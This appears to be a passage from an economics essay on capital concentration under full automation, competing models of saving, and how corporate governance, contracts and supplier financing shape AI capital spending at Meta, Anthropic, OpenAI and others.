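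In their later paper *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save. They show that when investors can trade claims on every possible event, long-run survival depends on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Each investor has an index, equal to the logarithm of her discount factor minus a measure of the error in her beliefs, and only investors with the highest index keep a share of wealth in the long run. Suppose one investor values next year's satisfaction at 99 per cent of this year's, and another at 97 per cent. If the more patient investor thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the other knows it is fair, the first investor's mistake almost exactly cancels her advantage in patience.

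The result assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds, which is a poor fit for a rapidly growing AI economy. It can also fail when investors cannot trade claims on every event. An investor who overestimates future returns may then save so much that she outlasts people with more accurate beliefs. So an owner who overestimates AI's prospects would not necessarily lose her place in the market.

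### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel combine these results with a forecast about technology. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or shocks such as wars interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think his argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in a fully automated future.

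Trammell and Patel assume that capital will become a good substitute for labour. At present, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. It also reduces capital owners' combined share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution is below one. This elasticity is the percentage change in firms' ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 published estimates that robustly supports, at least for the United States, the view that capital does not substitute easily for labour. They expect this to change once robots can do everything a worker does.

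If robots could build and operate new factories, returns would stop falling as capital accumulated. New factories would not lack workers, so owners could keep adding them without making the existing ones much less valuable. Historically, falling returns kept inequality from compounding, even though some families saved far more than others.

The argument also requires some people to keep saving more than others, for whatever reason. Trammell and Patel measure the resulting income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is now 0.42, and the highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation the coefficient might stabilise at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the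 same return. If the differences in saving and returns persisted, it would keep rising towards 1.

Finally, the process continues only if nothing resets it. Heirs who squander a fortune today can still earn wages, but in an automated economy they would have almost no way to recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending. Foundations could grow too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earns 10 per cent can do that and grow as fast as B. Trammell and Patel expect returns to be many times higher than 5 per cent.

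They conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save the most and invest for long-run growth. The only real remedy they see is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. They accept that this tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does now, because owners would save less and the economy would grow by accumulating machines.

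### Objections and replies

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that AI may raise capital's share of income, but he thinks the share could stop at 70 or 80 per cent. For it to approach 100 per cent while labour keeps some value, capital would have to grow without limit, and its return would have to stay above depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting, however much capital there was. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, each unit of capital has to produce at least 33 per cent of its value every year, forever. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also raises the required return, because it makes last year's machines obsolete.

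More productive replacements offset part of that loss. Albrecht is still right that easy substitution does not guarantee unlimited growth, but ownership can become concentrated without unlimited growth. In Becker's economy, returns fall and accumulation stops, yet the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. Albrecht's objection implies that everyone else keeps earning wages, which limit income inequality.

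Trammell and Patel added a clarification to the essay on 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht published. They said they had used "full automation" to mean an economy in which labour is no longer necessary, although people might still work and even earn very high wages.

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt the workers it was meant to help. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and a government takes half of capital income, capital has to earn 10 per cent before tax. Owners let the capital stock shrink until it earns that much, and workers with less equipment earn less. This objection matters most during a long transition in which people still live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, people without capital could gain more from payments funded by the tax than they lose in pay. Trammell and Patel had already noted that, in an economy that grows by accumulating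 capital, a flat tax on consumption with the proceeds shared equally would not discourage saving. But it would also let ownership keep concentrating, and preventing that would require taxing the wealthy at higher rates.

Trammell considers another objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Part of the appeal of a concert is that people perform it. If machines made everything else abundant, owners might prefer one more ticket to another doubling of their other possessions, and they would spend a growing share of their money on human performers. Trammell replies that people keep inventing new things to want. For example, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent today, because other companies introduced new drinks instead of making more of the existing ones.

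He adds that rich people can compete for status by investing as well as by spending, and that over time wealth will go to the people who prefer to invest. In principle, two owners trying to outdo each other's capital stocks could push capital's share of income towards 100 per cent. Imas objected in the interview with Patel that if people had all the capital-made goods they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would consume more. Trammell answered that anyone who never had enough would save more than the others and end up with most of the wealth. The argument works with only a few such people, and some seem to exist already, but only if governments leave their fortunes alone.

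Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it "basic math". But he rejects assumptions that they leave mostly unstated. He sees no reason why humans would keep owning the capital once AI systems invest better than they do, or why property rights would survive such a change. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects those instructed to maximise returns to end up with all of it.

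The essay contains little about AI systems as owners. By June, Patel was himself raising the possibility that competition would favour firms and AI agents that keep growing. "Whether competition favours machines that build more machines" examines that possibility. The two parts of Mowshowitz's objection have opposite implications for saving. AI owners that maximise returns would probably save even more than patient humans, but human owners who expect to lose their property have a reason to spend it while they can.

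### Whether AI would raise total saving

Even if the most patient people eventually own everything, AI could reduce total saving before that happens. Three models produce different results, mainly because they differ in who receives the income and why those people save.

In Caballero's model, workers spend all their wages and capitalists do all the saving. Capitalists also enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, so the richer they are, the lower the return they will accept. In a steady state the return they require is

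R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is their discount rate, W is their wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If ρ is 5 per cent, they require 5 per cent when θW is close to zero, 2.5 per cent when it is 1, and 1 per cent when it is 4.

As AI takes over tasks, more income goes to these capitalists. During this phase, firms add AI and conventional equipment together, which keeps the payout per unit of capital constant. Richer owners require a lower payout to invest, so they keep adding capital once the stock passes a threshold. They stop at a high steady state, where firms have deployed all the AI they can use and payouts have started to fall again. If the stock starts below the threshold, the economy returns to a low steady state with little AI.

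In Caballero's model, the economy moves from the low state to the high one only if investors are too optimistic for a while, which raises share prices and investment. The optimism fades as evidence comes in. If investors learn at an initial rate of 20 per cent a year, it falls to half its starting level after five years and a third after ten. If owners have built enough capital by the time it fades, share prices fall but the economy continues to the high state. Otherwise, the boom collapses and the economy drifts back to the low state.

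Capitalists finance the boom by consuming less. The interest rate rises during the boom but ends up lower once the economy settles at a higher capital stock. Wages never fall below their starting level. Caballero chose the numbers in his simulations for illustration, so the simulations show that an AI boom could permanently raise the capital stock, but not how likely that is.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, 2015) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, people work when young, save part of their wages, and spend everything when old. Programmers write code that lasts for years, and as old code accumulates, firms need less new code and pay less for it. The young then earn less and save less, while the old spend any income they gain from AI, so the next generation inherits a smaller capital stock. For example, if the young save half their wages and AI cuts those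 wages from 100 to 70, the capital they provide for the next period falls from 50 to 35. After an initial boom, output can fall below where it started.

The models therefore disagree mostly about what owners do with their money before they die. Benzell and colleagues leave out bequests, while Caballero's capitalists live forever and like being rich. Trammell and Patel cite an earlier paper by Sachs and Kotlikoff with a similar mechanism, and conclude that inheritance would become far more important in an automated economy. They also cite evidence that around half of bequeathed money is left because people died sooner than they had planned for. Real owners are probably somewhere in between, but Caballero's assumption seems closer for the people who own most of the companies, since the richest tenth of American households hold 93 per cent of household-owned public stock. A fall in young workers'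 saving would matter more in a country where pension savings finance much of the investment.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds a reason to save before AI has replaced anybody. In this model, AI will eventually take over all human labour, and each household will then control a share of the AI workers that depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main version the share is proportional, so a household that is 10 per cent richer than another gets 10 per cent more AI labour. Every household therefore saves more beforehand to try to get ahead of the others. Since they all start out identical and save equally, they give up consumption without gaining a larger share.

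The race raises interest rates. The one-year rate starts at 9.85 per cent when Maresca bases the arrival date on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at 16.34 per cent with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which give AI a higher chance of arriving soon. Without the race it is about 3 per cent in both cases. The return on capital falls because households are building so much of it. They still hold it because it gives them a claim on future AI labour, so borrowers have to pay lenders enough to compensate them for giving up that claim.

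When households race to control AI labour, they at first save around 80 per cent of output, which Maresca calls extreme. Without the race, they save less than they do now and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Changing the assumption about who will control AI labour therefore reverses the effect of AI on saving. The extra saving can't speed up AI in this model, because Maresca fixes in advance the probability that AI arrives in each year and holds the total supply of AI labour constant.

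Caballero cites Andrews and Farboodi (2025), who found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI model releases. Maresca's model implies that yields should have risen if investors took those releases as news that AI would arrive sooner. Caballero reads the fall as a sign of the lower long-run interest rate that his own model predicts, although that model also predicts that rates will rise during the boom.

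## Who controls AI spending inside companies

Savers provide the money for AI, but most never choose how a company spends it. Meta, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives a company's directors the power to manage its business. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers, but not on the budget.

Managers usually initiate capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Product and research teams estimate how much computing power they will need, and the finance department compares each project's expected return with the cost of financing it. The chief executive turns the projects that pass into a yearly plan. The board approves the total, and typically any single project above a certain size. Directors can refuse a project, but they rarely hear about those that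 managers dropped, so managers' preferences shape the plan before the board votes on it.

A shareholder who dislikes a company's AI spending plan can sell her shares. If many do, the share price falls and the company gets less money for any new shares it issues, but its existing chip orders still stand. She can also vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. She can sue too, though Delaware judges generally won't second-guess an investment that disinterested directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it lost money.

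### Managers with spare cash

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), by the economist Michael Jensen, gives the classic reason to distrust managers with spare cash. Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would do best to receive this cash and invest it elsewhere, but managers tend to keep it and spend it on projects that earn too little, because running a larger company gives them more power and often higher pay.

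Suppose a company's operations generate 100 in cash, it has good uses for 60, and its shareholders could earn 8 per cent elsewhere. Managers put the other 40 into a data centre that returns 3 per cent. The company reports an extra 1.2 a year in profit, but the shareholders could have earned 3.2. Free cash flow was 40 by Jensen's definition but zero by the usual accounting measure, cash from operations minus capital expenditure, because that measure subtracts spending on bad projects as well as good ones. A company can therefore report no free cash flow and still have the problem Jensen described.

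Jensen's main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept drilling when the returns no longer covered their cost of capital, and they bought businesses unrelated to oil, including a retailer (Mobil) and an office-equipment maker (Exxon). Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can later cut a dividend they promised but have to make debt payments or risk losing the company.

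Jeremy Stein, another economist, described the opposite failure in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers care about today's share price, and investors judge a company partly by its current earnings. A manager can raise those earnings by putting off a worthwhile investment. Investors expect this and discount every company's earnings, so a manager who refused to do it would make her company look worse than it is. Long projects then go unfunded even though managers and investors are all acting rationally.

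In a survey of more than 400 executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005), 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

Founders who keep most of the votes don't have to worry as much about the share price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That fits Stein's argument but doesn't prove it, because investors are more willing to give up votes in a company that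 already looks strong, so founders of better companies may have found it easier to keep control.

Jensen was writing about mature businesses with large profits and few good ways to invest them. Search and advertising fit that description rather well. Whether AI does depends on whether the data centres will earn back their cost, which the section "Whether companies reinvest too much or too little" discusses.

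### Spending against cash flow in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

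Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it pays for new assets. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) gives the figures below for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives those for Meta. Alphabet's come from its results for 2025. The figures cover different periods, so small differences between companies mean little.

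| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Spending as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 174% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% |
| Microsoft | October to December 2025 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 105% |
| Amazon | Year to March 2026 | 148.5 | about 147 | 99% |
| Alphabet | Year to December 2025 | 165 | 91 | 55% |

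Alphabet's spending plan for 2026 exceeds its 2025 operating cash flow by as much as $40 billion. It looks cautious only because its row is the oldest of those covering a full year. Its free cash flow had turned negative by late October, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Oracle started much lower, spending only 47 per cent of its operating cash flow in its 2022 financial year.

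These totals include warehouses and offices, because the companies do not consistently report AI investment separately. Microsoft's figures still allow a rough estimate of the reinvested share. Its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year, and its capital expenditure was about that much in a single quarter. If all of that spending went to AI and continued at the same pace, the reinvested share would be about 4, and if only half did, about 2. AI income could not have paid for either, so most of the money must have come from Microsoft's older software and cloud businesses, or from outside the company. AI income therefore does not yet limit how much Microsoft's managers can invest in AI.

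The older businesses may not bring in enough cash to cover the spending for much longer. Murugaboopathy and Dogra add up analysts' forecasts for the five companies and find that, from 2025 to 2027, yearly operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion and yearly capital expenditure by about $534 billion, or $1.57 of extra spending for each extra dollar of cash. Forecasts like these have been unreliable. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 spending from $485 billion to about $730 billion.

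### What lenders and landlords gain

A company that invests out of profit doesn't have to persuade outsiders to fund it. When its spending exceeds its operating cash flow, it has to use up savings, stop buying back shares, sell new ones or borrow. Oracle's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026, and it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion through debt and new shares.

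Companies that build data centres to rent out have larger debts relative to their size. CoreWeave, for example, had $35.6 billion of loan principal to repay, including $4.4 billion due in the second half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its net interest bill for the first half of 2026 was $1.18 billion, more than twice that of a year earlier.

Lenders can refuse a loan or attach conditions to it, such as a ceiling on total debt or a right to seize the chips. Bond buyers influence spending mostly through the interest rate. A data centre that returns 9 per cent is worth building with money borrowed at 6 per cent but not at 10. Landlords decide which tenants get a building and how long they must stay. Together these groups can make an AI company spend less than its managers and board would like. Outsiders could not easily do this to Microsoft when it paid for everything from its own income.

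Lenders' influence over a company depends on how badly it needs their money. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it can turn down harsh terms, while CoreWeave has much less choice. Oracle's share price fell by 36 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, and the company still intended to expand, which suggests that a fall in the share price alone doesn't stop a company if it can still borrow.

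By Jensen's reasoning, borrowing should improve decisions, because managers then have to convince people who could lose money. This check works less well when the lender has little at stake in the project. If a rich parent company guarantees the loan, the bank will be repaid about as reliably whether or not the data centre is a good investment.

### Contracts that outlast the decision

Companies also commit to future spending without borrowing, through long leases and purchase commitments. The customer promises to pay for computing power over many years, often before the supplier has built it. The supplier wants this promise because a data centre is hard to put to another use, and because its own lenders consider the tenant's commitment before they consider the building.

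Suppose a company with AI revenue of 100 a year signs a contract to spend 50 a year on new compute for ten years. Its reinvested share is 0.5. If revenue doubles and it buys nothing else, the share falls to 0.25. If revenue drops to 40, the share rises to 1.25, and neither the managers nor anyone who replaces them can reduce it without breaking the contract. They might rent out the capacity, but probably at a low price, since the slump is likely to have hurt other AI companies too.

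### Meta's founder and its need for outside money

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined. He owns 13.4 per cent of the company but holds 60.6 per cent of the votes, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Most of his shares are Class B, which have ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys have one. Meta (2026) counted 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at its annual meeting in May, which gave Class B two-thirds of the votes. Zuckerberg is also chief executive and chairman, so he can propose spending and choose the directors who approve it.

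Zuckerberg cannot make investors provide new money, however, and Meta's managers expected to need a lot of it. In May they showed the board three scenarios that involved raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, perhaps starting in autumn 2026. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors he would not support a large sale of shares that reduced his voting power. The committee met 33 times over eight months, and Gerut reports that its members at one point talked about resigning.

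Meta will create Class C shares, which carry no votes, on 19 January 2027. Every shareholder will receive one for each share held, and Meta can then sell more to raise capital. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records that companies controlled by Zuckerberg and his wife approved the change in writing with 56.1 per cent of the votes, so Meta notified the other shareholders without asking them to vote.

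Gerut estimates that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, so it was not in immediate danger. But Meta also dilutes his votes by paying staff in shares, which came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It used to offset this dilution by buying back stock. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 and has since stopped, which frees the cash for AI. Issuing non-voting shares lets Meta keep that cash without diluting Zuckerberg's votes.

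Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes an agreement in which the directors won limits on Zuckerberg's sales of his Class C shares. He can sell a fifth of them freely. To sell any of the rest, he has to sell or convert an equal number of voting shares, so he can't cash out most of his stake and keep control.

Buyers of Class C shares get no vote, so they can influence Meta only through the price they offer. If they dislike this enough that Meta has to give them shares worth $110 billion to raise $100 billion, the existing owners would lose $10 billion. Zuckerberg, who owns 13.4 per cent of the company, would bear about $1.3 billion of that, and the other owners would pay the remaining $8.7 billion for a financing plan that protects his control. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). Meta's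 committee had anticipated part of the criticism, arguing that the company should be ready to sell shares before Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI used up the money investors were willing to provide.

### Did the fall in Meta's shares change its plans?

Meta's free cash flow was $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and to minus $2.1 billion in the third. When Meta announced those results on 21 October, it raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the upper end at $145 billion. Its shares closed 7 per cent lower the next day.

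*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in Meta's shares to investors' growing concern about data centre spending. That is plausible, but hours before the results a judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over a privacy scandal, and the shares at first rose by more than 5 per cent in late trading.

There is no sign that the fall made Meta spend less. It had said it expected to "continue investing aggressively", and it had not yet set a budget for 2027. Meta was also moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI, so the pressure on cash affected that business first.

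A few weeks is too short a period to judge by, but Meta's shares had fallen over the same worry a year earlier. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, an investor campaign, attributes a $214 billion loss of market value in October 2025 to alarm over AI spending. Meta went on to spend far more despite this clear objection from shareholders. Analysts expected its capital expenditure in 2026 to be almost double that of 2025.

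Zuckerberg's voting control can't fully explain Meta's spending. Amazon and Microsoft have a single class of ordinary shares and no majority shareholder, and they too were spending roughly all of their operating cash flow. If voting control were the main cause, Meta should stand out in the table more than it does. We would expect this similarity if competition limits the companies' choices, but also if their managers share the same optimistic view of AI. A comparison made while investors remain willing to pay can't separate the two explanations.

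### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Anthropic's public shareholders have even less say than Meta's. The founders hold a single share with more votes than all the others combined, and they also own some of the ordinary stock. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The founders don't control the board, however. The general vote fills three of its seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, fills the other four. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their vote, Lichtenberg explains, their share is split the same way as the public's votes.

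The trust could therefore stop a spending plan only indirectly, by replacing the directors who approve it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose, which its *Form S-1* (2026) gives as developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty would give them a legal defence if they spent less on compute than profit alone would justify. It would also give them an equally good defence if they spent more, since Anthropic could argue that a safety-minded company needs the best models. No public dispute over spending seems to have tested the trust's power.

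Anthropic's largest outside owners, Amazon with 14.6 per cent and Google with 13.4 per cent after the stock-market listing in November 2026, hold only non-voting shares. Their influence over the company comes from their contracts.

### What Anthropic has already promised to buy

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $452 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. A director who joins the board in 2035 will therefore inherit obligations that the 2026 board approved.

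Anthropic has $70.7 billion in bills due in the twelve months from 1 October 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $16.9 billion in the third quarter. At the third quarter's pace, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the bills. At double that pace, the bills would take about half of revenue. Some of the money pays for serving existing customers, so not all of it counts as reinvestment, but the decision to spend it has already been made.

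Anthropic must pay three cloud suppliers a total of at least $276 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

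Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is much looser because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic can leave if demand is lower than expected, but SpaceXAI, which builds competing models, can also withdraw the computing power. By then, Anthropic would be paying about $3.1 billion a month for it.

Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic's guaranteed minimum payments to the three cloud companies are more than 25 times that amount.

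Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. A one-in-ten chance of slower growth still matters for a company with obligations this large, and that estimate depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's own forecast.

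So far revenue has grown faster than spending on compute. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 per cent of its revenue a year later. Over that year, revenue grew about fourteenfold and compute spending about fourfold, so each 1 per cent of extra revenue came with roughly 0.5 per cent of extra spending. This makes m about 0.5 in the acceleration condition, well below the value of one that growth models usually assume. One unusual year can't establish a pattern. The managers were also signing contracts for later years while current spending lagged, so the figure could rise again without any new decision.

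Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock-market listing. That amount and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the listing cover a little over half of the company's obligations due by the end of 2030. Customers or new investors have to provide the remaining $200 billion or so, plus the money for all its other spending.

### OpenAI's foundation and its funders

At OpenAI, a non-profit has the formal power to overrule management. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint every director of the company that develops and sells the models, and to remove them at any time. It has this power even though its stake in the company at the restructuring, about 26 per cent, was slightly smaller than Microsoft's, about 27 per cent.

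The formal power of OpenAI's non-profit board has already failed once. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute was not about the compute budget, but a board that wanted to cut spending sharply would face the same people. Staff who own shares and funders who sell computing power would have a financial reason to resist.

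Microsoft has also had a say through its contracts. OpenAI once had to give Microsoft the chance to supply any new computing capacity before going elsewhere, a right of first refusal that Microsoft gave up in the restructuring. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion. Some of the $1.4 trillion rested on preliminary agreements that the parties could still change.

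### When suppliers finance their customers

Chip and cloud companies increasingly provide the money that their customers spend on chips and cloud services. When Anthropic went public, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares in a private sale. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

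A chip maker might invest 10 in an AI company, which spends the 10 on chips that cost 4 to make. The chip maker then has its 10 back, reports sales of 10, and owns shares priced at 10 for an outlay of 4. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses the 4. That looks like a bargain if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. But when factories are sold out, another customer would have paid 10 in cash for the same chips, so the shares effectively cost the chip maker 10.

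AI companies often raise money that is tied to a specific purpose. Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone in computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips arrive and go into use, and paid half of that at the listing. If Anthropic's managers held back on new compute, they would lose some of this financing, so they couldn't spend the same money on something else. Terms like these push up the reinvested share even if the managers aren't particularly eager to reinvest.

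Nvidia proposed something similar to OpenAI in September 2025, in a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. A month later, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. Here the customer receives shares in the supplier instead of the reverse, and its reward for buying more chips grows with AMD's share price.

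Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers to lend it money for the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the loans carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion. By then the equipment might be close to obsolete, and Anthropic would have decided to get the chips before deciding how to pay for them.

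Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But the effect on spending doesn't require pressure, because the terms already reward buying. A supplier that finances its customers can also see how much computing power they use, so it may judge their plans better than an ordinary bondholder could.

The arrangements become most dangerous when demand falls. Google still has $10 billion of financing available to Anthropic under an earlier agreement, and it can defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic has beaten those targets so far. If it began to miss them, Google could withhold funding while Anthropic still owed the minimum payments for Google's computing power. Google would have reason to be lenient, because it would also own shares in Anthropic. But Google's order book would be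 smaller and its investment worth less, and its own shareholders might want the cash.

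## How AI labs divide computing power

A contract for chips sets how much compute an AI lab has, but someone still has to decide how to use the chips each day. When a lab uses an hour of chip time for research that a customer would have paid for, it reinvests the lost revenue in better AI without ordering anything or borrowing money.

Company accounts are a poor record of the revenue a lab gives up when it uses computing power for research. Suppose a lab rents an hour of computing for $2 and uses it for research, when a customer would have paid $4 for it. The accounts show $2 of research spending, but the lab has given up $4 in revenue. If no customer wanted the hour, the lab has given up no revenue, but the accounts still show $2. The reinvested share is based on spending, so it can understate or overstate what a lab sacrifices for research.

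### The best split of 100 units

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for a year and can sell as many as it likes for 1 each. If it puts R units into research, it loses R in revenue but gets a four-in-five chance of a better model, which would be worth 20√R in extra profit on the day it goes on sale. The expected value on that day is 0.8 × 20√R, or 16√R. The square root gives research diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the gain. The lab discounts later income at a rate of 25 per cent a year, so 100 received in a year is worth 80 today.

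The last three columns show the discounted value of the better model minus the revenue lost:

| Units for research | Revenue lost | Expected value at launch | Net gain, launch in 2 years | Net gain, launch in 1 year | Net gain, launch in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 25.0 | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 80 | 26.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 |
| 36 | 36 | 96 | 25.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 |
| 49 | 49 | 112 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
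| 64 | 64 | 128 | 17.9 | 38.4 | 50.5 |

The lab should move units into research until the last one adds only as much expected value as a customer would have paid for it. This happens at R = (8δ)² units of research, where δ is today's value of 1 received at launch. The best amount is about 26 units when the model takes two years to launch, 41 when it takes one, and 51 when it takes six months. The sooner research yields returns, the more chips the lab should move from customers to research. A lab that did this as its models improved would raise its reinvested share, which makes the acceleration condition easier to meet.

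The net gain changes slowly near the best split. With a launch in one year, cutting research from 41 units to 25 takes away nearly 40 per cent of its compute but reduces the lab's total only from 141 to 139, or about 1.4 per cent. Executives who strongly favour research or sales could therefore act on that preference with little loss to the lab, and a board would find it hard to show that they had chosen badly. This depends on how returns vary with compute. If research produced nothing below some minimum scale, a cut could reduce the total sharply.

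### Research and customers since 2024

*Inference* is the running of a finished model, while research and development (R&D) covers the compute used to make the next one. The table below combines Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 with its breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split at roughly even, which the table applies to the $16.3 billion of cloud spending in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

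| Company | Period | R&D compute ($m) | Inference ($m) | R&D as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

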